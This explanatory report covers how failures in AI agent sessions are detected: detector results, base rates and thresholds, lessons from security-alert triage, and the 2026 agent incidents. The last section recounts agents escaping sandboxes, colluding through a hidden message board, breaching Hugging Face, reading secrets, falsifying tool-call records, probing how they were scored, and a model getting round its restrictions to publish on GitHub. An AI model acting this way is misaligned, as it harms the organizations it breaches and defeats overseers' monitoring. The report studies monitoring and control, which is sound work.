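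Accuracy at naming the step where an agent failed is hard to interpret without a simple baseline. On three of the τ-bench sets that Naagarajan and Streif examined, always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time, because when an agent gave up, the label was placed at that point. They propose reporting only the gain over the best rule of this kind. Some published methods do beat such rules. On one part of Who&When, a set of failed multi-agent sessions, the best published system names the right step in 52% of cases, against 16% for always naming the first step.

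The labels used to score detectors are uncertain. TRAIL, a 2025 collection of agent traces with marked errors, was an early test for models that read traces. Naagarajan and Streif counted more than one marked error in 81% of its 143 traces, and four on average, so naming a single failing step usually means choosing among several. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which reuses some existing labels after checking them, had two people find the first mistake in each session. Their agreement on the step had a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is good agreement for such a task, but a detector could still be marked wrong for a defensible choice.

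### The results side by side

An asterisk in the table below marks a figure calculated from a study's other results. The figures for TraceAegis and for DeepSeek-V3 alone come from Liu and colleagues.

| Detector and test | Signals used | Failures in the data | Recall | Precision | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, XGBoost, stock market | trace features | 62% | 97.0% | 99.8% | 0.4%* |
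| Same, writing | trace features | 64% | 98.8% | 93.4% | 12%* |
| SVDD, stock market | trace features | 62% | 96.4% | 97.9% | 3%* |
| SVDD, writing | trace features | 64% | 97.7% | 87.5% | 24%* |
| Zavrak, XGBoost, RAS-Eval | text of tool calls | 86% | 92.7% | 99%* | 7.1% |
| Random forest, RAS-Eval | text of tool calls | 86% | 96.6% | 97%* | 19.1% |
| GraphSAGE, RAS-Eval | text and links of tool calls | 86% | 76.9% | 98%* | 10.7% |
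| XGBoost, ATBench | text of tool calls | 50% | 64.3% | 70%* | 27.4% |
| TraceAegis, hospital | gateway tool-call records | 50%* | 96.3% | 96.7% | 3%* |
| TraceAegis, purchasing | gateway tool-call records | 50%* | 93.3% | 93.0% | 7%* |
| DeepSeek-V3 alone, hospital | gateway tool-call records | 50%* | 77.7% | 94.0% | 5%* |
| Naagarajan and Streif, fused | internal states, tool errors, text | 87% | 63.2% | 97.8% | 10% (target) |
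| Same, text only | text of the agent's messages | 87% | 62.5% | 97.8% | 10% (target) |

Zavrak quotes a false positive rate of 66.7% for the study of temporal attack patterns, which would be by far the highest in the table.

Detectors can be compared fairly safely within a study but not across studies, because each study uses its own definition of failure. The precision column is the least useful for an operator. Precision is high mainly because at least half of the sessions in every test were failures. Naagarajan and Streif calculate that the precision of their fused detector would drop from 98% to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did.

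Every detector in the table reads only records from the agent's side, with no ledger, database log or other external record, so none of them tests the comparison that exposes the double refund.

### A test that removes one signal at a time

None of these studies combines an agent's traces, metrics, logs and external records and then removes each source in turn. The ablations on ordinary services did this for metrics, logs and traces. For agents, the nearest equivalents are Zavrak's comparison of metadata with content and Naagarajan and Streif's comparison of single signals with combined ones. Liu and colleagues removed analysis steps from TraceAegis, and F1 on the hospital agent fell from 0.965 to 0.756 without the splitting into units and to 0.908 without the learned conditions. Both steps use the same tool-call records, so these results don't compare data sources.

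A proper test of a detector needs many sessions in which researchers know what went wrong, and fault injection can supply them. The natural place to inject a fault is the boundary between the agent and its tools. The simulator by Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues already injects faults there, but they used it to measure agent reliability, not to test detectors. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes Aegis, which uses controlled faults to create training data for models that identify which agent caused a failure.

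It also describes SymTrace, which is used to test repairs by replaying a session up to a chosen point, changing something there and letting the agent continue. The same method could produce matched pairs of sessions. The agent would work up to the refund call, then one copy would continue normally while the other wouldn't receive the reply. Both copies would have the same task, model and earlier history, so a detector couldn't succeed by recognizing the model, as it might on RAS-Eval.

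Researchers would then train one detector on all four signals and four more that each omit a different signal, using tasks that don't appear in the test. They would set a threshold for each detector on separate healthy sessions so that all five have the same false positive rate. Otherwise a detector could gain recall by raising more alarms. They should also report results separately for each kind of failure, because a ledger may not help detect a stuck agent but may provide almost all the evidence of a double refund, and an average would hide this difference.

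An injected fault doesn't always cause a failure, because the agent may recover, so whether a run is labeled a failure should depend on what happened to the money or the data.

However, the detector shouldn't receive the same perfect ledger that supplies the labels. A detector that reads the ledger used to define double refunds will find every one, just as Mishra and Sharad's gateway scored 100% against its own records. The simulator should hide the true state from the detector and provide the kind of ledger a shop would receive, with late entries, missing fields and some records that match no call.

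## False alarms, missed failures and the choice of threshold

Failures are much rarer in real use than in the agent tests, and the rarer they are, the more an alarm's usefulness depends on the false positive rate. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) made this argument about programs that search a computer system's records for signs of an attack.

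### From base rate to precision

Let *p* be the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Failures that raise an alarm make up a share *pr* of all sessions, and healthy sessions that raise one make up (1 − *p*)*f*. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two, which is an application of Bayes' theorem:

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 sessions a day and 100 of them fail. A detector with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% raises 95 true alarms and 999 false ones, so its precision is 95 / 1,094, or about 9%.

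Better recall would barely raise precision. A detector that caught all 100 failures would still have a precision of 9%, because the 999 false alarms would remain. Reducing the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 49%.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) uses the example of a small network that produces a million audit records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000 records. Even a detector that never misses an intrusion then needs a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real.

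Axelsson expected staff to start ignoring such a detector. No experiments had tested this for intrusion alarms, but research on operators in power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting a device well before its precision falls that low.

### A second check

Precision improves if a second check examines each alarm before a person does. Suppose this check compares the agent's records with external ones, and passes 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones. About 86 true alarms and 50 false ones remain, so precision rises from 9% to 63%. However, the check also rejects nine or ten true alarms, which lowers overall recall from 95% to about 86%.

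The 5% figure must be measured on the detector's own false alarms, since a check that works well on ordinary healthy sessions may do badly on these. For example, the detector might react to timeouts, and the second check might look for payments missing from the ledger. If the payment company has a slow hour, healthy sessions will have more timeouts and their ledger entries will arrive late, so the same sessions will trigger both.

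If shared errors like these cause the second check to pass half of the false alarms, about 500 remain alongside the 86 true alarms, and precision is only about 15%.

Adding more checks of the same kind is a poor way to raise precision. Even if each one again halved the remaining false alarms and kept 90% of the true ones, it would take five to reach 64% precision, and only 56 of the original 95 true alarms would be left. Having signals with independent errors therefore matters more than having many signals. For example, three records of the same misleading reply all share its error.

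### All signals, any signal or a weighted score

Several detectors can also examine every session at the same time. The table below is based on three hypothetical detectors with independent errors. Each has a false positive rate of 1%, catches 80% of the failures visible in its own signal, and also flags 1% of other failures. The last column is again based on 99,900 healthy sessions a day.

| Alarm when | Recall, failure visible in all three signals | Recall, failure visible in one signal | False alarms per day |
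|---|---|---|---|
| all three agree | 51% | under 0.1% | 0.1 |
| at least two agree | 90% | 1.6% | 30 |
| any one fires | 99% | 80% | 2,967 |

Requiring signals to agree eliminates almost all false alarms, but it also misses almost all failures that appear in only one signal. Raising an alarm on any signal catches those failures but produces roughly three times as many false alarms as a single detector. The two rules give more similar results when the signals' errors are correlated, as they are for the stuck agent.

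A weighted score can give more weight to alarms that are stronger evidence. If a detector has recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, an alarm multiplies the odds of a failure by *r*/*f*, and the absence of an alarm multiplies them by (1 − *r*)/(1 − *f*). The score is the sum of the logarithms of these multipliers across detectors. A detector with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate multiplies the odds by 80 when it fires and by about 0.2 when it doesn't. A ledger comparison with 60% recall and a 0.01% false positive rate multiplies them by 6,000 when it fires. If the odds of a failure start at 1 to 999, that one alarm raises the probability to 86%.

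A detector's silence should lower the score only if the detector can normally detect the failure in question. After the ledger alarm, the probability drops from 86% to 20% if two ordinary detectors don't fire. Neither can detect a double refund, however, so their silence shouldn't change the probability of one. It's therefore better to calculate a separate score for each kind of failure than one score for "something is wrong".

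### The cost of a mistake

The best threshold depends on how much harm false alarms and missed failures each cause. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) makes this point about security alerts, where a missed attack and an unnecessary investigation have very different consequences.

Let *q* be the probability that a session has failed, given all the evidence about it. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *C*ꜰ, where *C*ꜰ is the cost of a false alarm. Staying silent has an expected cost of *q* × *C*ᴍ, where *C*ᴍ is the cost of a miss. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

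*q* > *C*ꜰ / (*C*ꜰ + *C*ᴍ)

If reading a false alarm costs £5 of staff time and a missed double refund costs £80, the threshold is 5 / 85, or about 6%. The detector's alarms are real 9% of the time, so on average they are worth reading. For a failure that costs £10, the threshold would be 33%, and reading the same alarms would waste money. For a mistaken transfer of £50,000, it would be 0.01%, which is below the base rate of 0.1%. Under this rule the company would check every such transfer, so it might as well require approval beforehand.

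The same costs show whether the second check is worthwhile:

| Setup | False alarms per day | Missed failures per day | Daily cost, £80 per miss | Daily cost, £1,000 per miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0 | 100 | £8,000 | £100,000 |
| Detector alone | 999 | 5 | £5,400 | £10,000 |
| With an independent second check | 50 | 14.5 | £1,400 | £14,700 |
| With a second check that shares errors | 500 | 14.5 | £3,700 | £17,000 |

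The independent check removes 949 false alarms but also 9.5 real ones, so it lowers the total cost only if a miss costs less than about 100 times as much as a false alarm. It cuts the cost by about three quarters when a miss costs £80, but raises it when a miss costs £1,000, even though precision is seven times higher with the check.

The rule requires scores that are real probabilities, which most detectors don't produce. If a model is trained on data in which half of the sessions failed, and its scores are accurate for that data, a score of 0.99 means the odds of failure are 99 to 1. When only 1 in 1,000 sessions fails, the same evidence gives odds of 99 to 999, or a probability of 9%. A score of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.1%, so a default threshold of 0.5 would flag every session that was even slightly more likely to have failed than the average session.

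False alarms do more harm as they accumulate, because people have less attention for each alarm and read less carefully after seeing many false ones. A team that can read only 200 alarms a day may do better to rank the sessions and read the top 200 than to use a fixed threshold.

### Results from operations and security centres

The closest large-scale measurements come from cloud operations and from security operations centres, whose staff monitor an organization's computers for attacks. Their detection rules raise far more alerts than people can read. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites a study in which staff ignored 62% of alerts. Many centres therefore use software to group, rank or close alerts before anyone reads them.

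The best independent evidence is a test by Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, who work at the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE and RWTH Aachen University. Risk-based alerting gives each alert a score that depends partly on the other alerts around it. The researchers combined five scores:

- the severity that the rule's author assigned
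- the number of alerts on the same machine within a minute
- the number of different rules that fired there within an hour
- how rare that type of alert is
- how irregular its timing is

They tested a weighted average of the five scores on eight datasets, setting the weights for each dataset from the other seven. The mean AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.87 for the best single score (the number of different rules) and 0.72 for severity. Rarity and irregular timing did no better than chance on their own, and leaving both out changed the combined result very little.

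In one dataset of network alerts, 44 of 9,186 were real. If staff read only the 10% with the highest combined scores, they would see 43 of the 44, compared with about 29 if they read the top 10% by severity. They would still read about 21 alerts for each real one. In a second dataset, the top 10% by combined score contained 50 of 51 real alerts, compared with about 8 under the severity ranking.

Replacing the ordinary weighted average with a geometric mean lowered the mean AUROC only from 0.92 to 0.91. One score near zero pulls down the whole geometric mean, so it behaves more like a rule that requires the scores to agree. It might have done much worse if attacks had usually appeared in only one score.

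All the attacks were simulated, and only one of the eight datasets contains normal activity from a real company. Results on that dataset were among the best, which suggests that the artificial data wasn't simply easier. Before this test, the evidence for risk-based alerting came mainly from companies' own reports, such as claims that it had reduced alerts by 80% or by a factor of 800. Those figures are hard to interpret without knowing how many alerts for real attacks were removed along with the false ones.

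*Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)* (Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette, 2025) describes a model at the security company Sophos that learns from how analysts handled similar alerts and closes those they would probably dismiss. Over six months, it processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. To measure the model's misses, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts the model would have closed. The estimated false negative rate was 1.36%, or less than one wrongly closed alert per customer per week. In all but two cases, the security event behind a missed alert had also triggered other alerts.

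In a six-month dataset from Sophos, analysts had included 13% of all alerts in an investigation, compared with 34% of the alerts that the system left open. Precision was therefore about two and a half times as high among the open alerts. These are the vendor's own figures, but the sampling makes them more credible than a report that shows only a drop in alert volume.

Turcotte and colleagues also compared their system on public data with DeepCase, which groups related alerts on the same machine. DeepCase appeared to miss 33% of malicious alerts, compared with 9% for their own system. But DeepCase had declined to judge about 7% of all alerts, and the comparison counted the malicious ones among these as missed. Excluding the unjudged alerts, DeepCase missed about 7% of malicious alerts. If a person reads the alerts that a system can't judge, this lower figure is fairer.

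Grouping can also hide critical alerts. In *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) tested two existing methods on a large internet company's cloud services. One kept only the central alert in each group, and the other suppressed alerts that resembled a recent one. Both reduced alert volume by 87–91% but had low recall because they discarded some critical alerts.

Their own system learns which alerts keep appearing whether or not anything is wrong. On a gaming platform it reduced daily alerts from 300,000 to 15,000, with an F1 of 0.92 for keeping critical alerts. A system with that score could have lost anywhere from none to 15% of the critical alerts. Average recovery time fell from 156 to 21 minutes, but this can't be credited to alert filtering alone, because the company had also introduced automatic summaries and improved rules, and there was no comparison group.

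Language models can also collect more evidence about each alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested a system called AIDA on 1,247 alerts. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks, while the approach with the highest F1 among five others missed 40.4%. All six approaches had access to the same evidence, so the improvement came from how AIDA used it. AIDA escalated 18.4% of alerts and cost about $0.11 per alert examined. At that price, examining 100,000 sessions a day would cost about $11,000, compared with about $120 for examining only the 1,094 alarms from a cheaper detector.

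Readers can compare the studies with the second check in the example, which kept 90% of true alarms and 5% of false ones. An asterisk marks a figure calculated from the study's other results.

| Study | Share of alerts that were real | Real alerts kept | False alerts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uetz and colleagues, network alerts, top 10% | 0.5% | 98% | 10%* |
| Same, Windows alerts, top 10% | 3% | 98% | 7%* |
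| Turcotte and colleagues, Sophos | 13% | 98.6% | 30%* |
| Yu and colleagues, gaming platform | 4–6%* | 85–100%* | under 1%* |
| AIDA | 18%* | 96.9% | 1%* |

The assumed 5% is therefore plausible, but the largest live test let through six times as many false alerts. Its alerts had already gone through several filters, so the remaining false ones were probably harder to recognize. The definition of a "real" alert also differs. Sophos counted an alert as real if an analyst opened an investigation, while in the gaming data an alert was real if engineers had linked it to an incident.

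None of these results directly measures the time analysts saved. At Sophos, 90% of triage times were between roughly 1 and 16 minutes. At 8 minutes each, the 1,094 daily alarms in the example would take 146 hours to read, and the 135 that remain after an independent second check would take 18 hours. Uetz and colleagues also assumed that every alert takes the same time, and they note that analysts who don't trust a ranking may keep checking the low-priority alerts.

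### Waiting for more evidence

An operator can often reduce false alarms by waiting. Uetz and colleagues scored each alert using a window that extends before and after it, so a score with a one-hour window isn't final until 30 minutes after the alert. When they used only earlier alerts, the mean AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.75, barely above the 0.72 for severity. They call the drop manageable, but the version without later alerts scored 0.60 or less on three of the eight datasets.

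The half-hour delay also assumes that the rarity and irregular-timing scores use only earlier alerts. Both scores use day-long windows, so centring the windows on the alert would delay the final score by twelve hours. They work about as well without the later alerts.

Automated checks add much less delay, about 3 seconds per alert for Sophos's system and about 13 for AIDA. With agents, the longer delays usually come from waiting for the session to end or for external records. For example, Zavrak's detector evaluates a session only after its last tool call, so it is useful for audits but too late to stop a payment made during the session.

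Delay also changes the cost rule, because a later alarm can save less money. If the shop can recover only half of a duplicate refund by the time the alarm arrives, the alarm saves £40 instead of £80. The threshold then rises from 6% to 5 / 45, or 11%, and the detector's alarms, at 9% precision, are no longer worth reading. Waiting therefore has to improve precision enough to make up for the money lost in the meantime.

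*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules for how long to wait before responding to a detector's signals. The rules are a compromise between acting on every signal, which is expensive when attackers are rare, and ignoring the signals, which makes the detector useless.

The shop can also set a lower threshold for cheap, reversible actions. If holding a suspicious refund for ten minutes costs 20p in customer goodwill and could prevent an £80 loss, the threshold for holding it is 0.25%. The shop can hold the refund immediately and contact a person only if the ledger confirms the problem.

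### When thresholds go out of date

A threshold fits the sessions the operator used to set it. A new model may write longer answers, a new prompt may make the agent check its work twice, and a new tool may do in one call what used to take three. Each change can shift the scores of healthy sessions while the threshold stays the same.

Suppose that healthy and failing sessions both have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and that the threshold gives the 1% false positive rate and 95% recall of the earlier example. If a new model raises every score by half a standard deviation, false alarms increase from 999 to about 3,400 a day, which the team will notice. If it lowers every score by the same amount, false alarms fall to about 240 a day, recall falls to 87%, and missed failures rise from 5 to 13 a day. The team sees fewer false alarms but doesn't see the missed failures, so the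 change looks like an improvement.

The company in Yu and colleagues' study had the same problem with ordinary cloud services. Its engineers usually assumed an alert rule would stay valid indefinitely, and fixed thresholds kept producing false alarms as traffic changed. AlertGuardian proposed changes to 1,174 rules, and engineers accepted 375 of them. They accepted over 80% of the proposals to merge duplicate rules, but only about 25% of the new thresholds and 11% of the time-based conditions, such as ignoring a daily spike. The engineers were evidently reluctant to let software decide how sensitive an alarm should be. The simulation that tested each proposal could also use only past alerts.

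When a rule raises a false alarm, the easiest response is to exclude that case, and people seldom remove the exclusion later. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) describes how such exclusions accumulate and persist in sets of security detection rules. In agent monitoring, an exclusion added in March for a tool that often timed out could still hide real failures in October, after someone had fixed the tool. An expiry date on each exclusion would force someone to review it.

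Reviewers find false alarms by reading the alarms, but they have to search for missed failures. Random sampling works poorly when missed failures are rare. In the example, the detector misses 5 failures among the roughly 99,000 sessions it doesn't flag, so a person who read 1,000 of those sessions every day would find one failure about every three weeks. The alarms that the second check rejects are a better place to look. It rejects about 960 a day, of which 9 or 10 are real failures, so a person who read 100 of them every day would find about one failure a day.

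Sophos samples equally from every category of alert so that common types don't dominate. It also leaves automatically closed alerts out of its training data. Otherwise the model would be trained on its own decisions as if they were correct, and would repeat its mistakes with more confidence.

After a change of model, prompt or tool, the operator needs sessions from the new version, including some with injected failures, because replayed old traces show only how the previous version behaved. About 10,000 healthy sessions are enough to measure a 1% false positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points. The company in the example could collect that many by sending a tenth of its traffic to the new version for a day, and it could set a separate threshold for that version.

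### What a study has to report

Four facts are necessary to judge whether a detector's trade-off between false alarms and misses is acceptable.

A detector's precision depends on the base rate, which can differ between the test and the setting where the detector would run. AIDA's precision was 95% when 18% of alerts were attacks. If only 1 in 1,000 alerts were attacks, its precision would be about 8%, assuming the same recall and a false positive rate of about 1.2%.

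A study should also report the operating threshold, how the researchers chose it, and the recall and false positive rate at that threshold. AUROC alone isn't enough, because an operator has to choose one threshold. If the detector leaves some cases undecided, the study has to explain how it handled them, since that alone changed DeepCase's miss rate from 7% to 33%.

The number of alarms per day shows the workload. A false positive rate of 1% means one false alarm a day for a team with 100 sessions a day and a thousand for a team with 100,000. The number on the busiest days matters as well as the average, because surges in alerts do the most damage, according to *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series* (2026). A study also needs to specify whether it counts alerts or incidents. One nine-day dataset from Yu and colleagues contained 2.85 million alerts and 138 incidents, so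 even a 95% reduction would leave about 1,000 alerts per incident.

The study should measure delay from the failure to the moment when a person or program can act on the alarm. A detector may need only 200 milliseconds to calculate a score, but if the payment ledger it needs doesn't arrive until the next morning, the customer may already have spent the second refund.

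## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about detection

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had entered other organizations' systems. In each case, time passed before anyone connected the harmful action to the agents. Such a delay can have three explanations. If no record of the problem existed, the remedy is to record more. If the record existed but nobody joined it to the records needed to interpret it, the remedy is a way to compare them. If someone joined the records and no alarm followed, the remedy is a better rule or threshold.

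### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents ran in sandboxes that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. Instead, they left messages for each other on an internal service that supplied software packages. They also reached the internet and broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

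| Date (UTC) | Event | Who held records of it | Who noticed at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training exchange messages and reach the internet | OpenAI | an internal team |
| 27 June | Agents in an evaluation scan the internal network | OpenAI | a monitoring tool, then on-call staff |
| 4–5 July | Agents' activity takes the package service down | OpenAI | a monitoring alert, then incident responders |
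| 8 July | Agents in new runs reach the internet | OpenAI | nobody, as far as OpenAI reports |
| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face, OpenAI and outside services | Hugging Face |
| 19 July | Agents attack OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI | a monitoring tool, then incident responders |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compare findings | both | both |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorts the company's security data, and several signals read together exposed the compromise. This is the clearest example in these incidents of joined records raising an alarm. Hugging Face's systems first leaked data to the agents at 04:38 on 11 July, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July, between 43 and 67 hours later.

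Hugging Face then rebuilt the intrusion by recovering the agents' actions from logs on an outside code sandbox they had used and matching them to its own platform logs. Schneier (2026) quotes the resulting technical timeline in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and starts two days before the first leak, so Hugging Face's own logs alone would probably have missed much of the preparation.

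### What linked the two companies

OpenAI held the agents' transcripts, and Hugging Face held the logs of what the agents had done to its servers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the intrusion had affected its data.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another outside service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this as the moment when OpenAI discovered that it was responsible. Hugging Face also reported finding the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package service during its investigation.

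No trace ID had passed between the companies, so the join depended on three values that the attack happened to leave in both companies' records. Such values are very unlikely to match by chance.

OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the network name. If Hugging Face already had it on 17 July, the companies could have made the connection in their first conversation.

### Why OpenAI noticed late

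OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face intrusion through an alert about the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI describes that attack as separate from the events that led to the intrusion. The alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, a little over eight days after the first leak at Hugging Face.

Little of this delay was due to missing records. OpenAI later dated the agents' renewed internet access to 00:06 on 8 July, so some record of it must have existed. The company is now adding sensors to individual machines, which suggests its records from them had gaps, but it doesn't say which events are missing.

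The earlier warnings are a better example of records that nobody joined. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, responders linked the network scan to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service as a message board. Yet OpenAI writes that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response were unaware of both the board and its significance. The information had not passed between teams, and a shared identifier in the data wouldn't have fixed that.

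The 27 June alert, two weeks before the breach, also fits none of the three explanations. The record existed, the tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to the right evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. This requires a fourth explanation, that people didn't take the alarm seriously enough. After the second alert, on 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to the package service. They took the service offline and fixed the flaws they had found, and evaluations resumed on 7 July.

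Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a response sooner. But alarms are hard to judge during a test of hacking skill, because even a run that stays within bounds includes activity that looks like an attack.

OpenAI's report doesn't give enough information to choose between the second and third explanations for 8 to 19 July. It doesn't specify whether any system was comparing the agents' records with network records then. If one was, its threshold may have been too high.

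Even after the alarm that worked, agents had time to do more damage. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37 on 19 July, five and a half hours after the alert. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A study that measured only the time before the alert would not count this delay.

### Rebuilding the agents' actions

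*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed independent account. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Over six days at OpenAI, they studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files. They estimate that roughly 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

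An investigation can easily miss most of a joint action. OpenAI first picked about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. When it later checked some 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack, it could trace only a quarter of them to an agent in that set. OpenAI then searched for transcripts that mentioned the message board, and the enlarged set covered a little over 90% of the board's activity. Searching for the shared location worked much better than searching for symptoms of the attack, but it required knowing that the board existed.

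Wijk and colleagues also tested the join directly by drawing 100 messages at random and looking for the action that wrote each one. They found the exact tool call for 93 messages and only the agent for another six. Some of the actions they couldn't find came from periods missing from the transcripts because a sandbox had reset.

The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time. They checked the method by hiding known times and predicting them from their neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The known times tend to cluster, so errors are probably larger away from the clusters. The estimates are precise enough to order events in an attack that lasted days, but would be too coarse to match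 payments within a two-second window.

Agents also falsified the record of one or more tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two statements may concern different copies of the records. Either way, Hugging Face's logs didn't depend on what the transcripts contained.

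Joining the records also changed the explanation of the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues matched the agents' messages to the reasoning behind them and concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Many of them already believed their tasks were impossible. A log of the files they took would have been consistent with either explanation.

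### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's evaluations

The dates of the other two cases are much less precise:

| Case | Harmful action | The agents' operator became aware | Operator reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July, publicly |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September, to the government |
| Three organizations, Anthropic | April or later | by 30 July | 30 July, publicly |

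OpenAI took one to three months to learn of the access to the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The further delay before September was in reporting, so better detection wouldn't have shortened it. To establish the cause, an investigator would have to match requests in the portal's access log to a particular agent run at OpenAI.

The dates fit all three explanations for the delay. If OpenAI found the access in transcripts it had kept since June, it already had the record, and the question is why nobody had searched it. If the first sign came from the portal's log, OpenAI may never have had a usable record. OpenAI's August report describes a search through millions of past runs. That search could have found the access, but the report doesn't mention Medicare.

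On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed breaches of three organizations in evaluations that went back to April. The three to four months between the earliest evaluation and the disclosure are an upper limit on the detection delay, because Anthropic could have noticed a breach before disclosing it. The relevant records would be Anthropic's transcripts and each organization's logs. To choose between the explanations, we would need to know when each breach happened, when someone first noticed it, and who noticed. The disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's, so Anthropic may have gone back through old records once it knew what to look for. That would rule out missing records as the explanation, but it is a guess based on the timing.

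### Monitoring sequences of actions

One proposed remedy is to monitor the whole sequence of an agent's actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a monitor. OpenAI published it on 20 July, the day the company connected its agents to Hugging Face, but the account concerns limited internal use of a model built to work for very long periods.

That model sometimes reached a forbidden result through steps that each looked acceptable. In another case, researchers had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour getting around its restrictions and then published the results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reviews the session so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

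OpenAI gives no detection rate or false positive rate. It replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions. A replay doesn't always produce the same behavior, so even an exact count would be hard to interpret. The test used only failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it can't show how many unknown ones the monitor would miss or how often it would interrupt a healthy session. OpenAI calls the first version deliberately conservative and is still tuning it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which implies that false alarms were common enough to matter.

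OpenAI rated all the missed actions low in severity. One was a command to kill every process that the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it ran, but the miss looks more serious when judged by what the command would have done.

In its August report, OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach and over nine days before the alert of 19 July. The claim is plausible because the agents often stated openly what they were doing, and OpenAI's earlier monitoring of reasoning had focused on internal coding work instead of research runs. But OpenAI makes the claim in hindsight and doesn't say how many false alarms there would be. According to Wijk and colleagues, tens of thousands of agents were launched in the July experiments. If 1% of 20,000 harmless runs triggered an urgent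 alert, staff would have 200 to judge. Under its new rules, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. An earlier alert also helps only if people act on it, as the one on 27 June shows.

The Hugging Face case is weaker evidence for monitoring sequences than it first appears, because much of the intrusion was visible in individual actions. OpenAI also tested its existing reviewer, a second model that checks individual tool calls when they need extra permissions. In preliminary experiments on runs from the incident, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run, but no such reviewer was checking those records at the time. OpenAI most clearly needed to join records to find out who had attacked Hugging Face and how the agents had worked together.

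### Why these cases give no detection rate

Nobody can calculate recall from disclosures, because they cover only failures that someone found. The cases here are also a small selection. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* notes that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. Two of the three cases come from evaluations, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what its models could do. An agent that handles refunds for a shop would fail in different ways and leave different records.

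Most of what is known also comes from the companies involved. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7–13 July. The investigators' own report gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but almost every transcript they read dates from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its internal investigation, so nearly all the evidence about why OpenAI noticed late comes from OpenAI.

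The independent findings also have limits. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They caught these agents making errors, such as overlooking a large amount of data, and expect that other errors remain.

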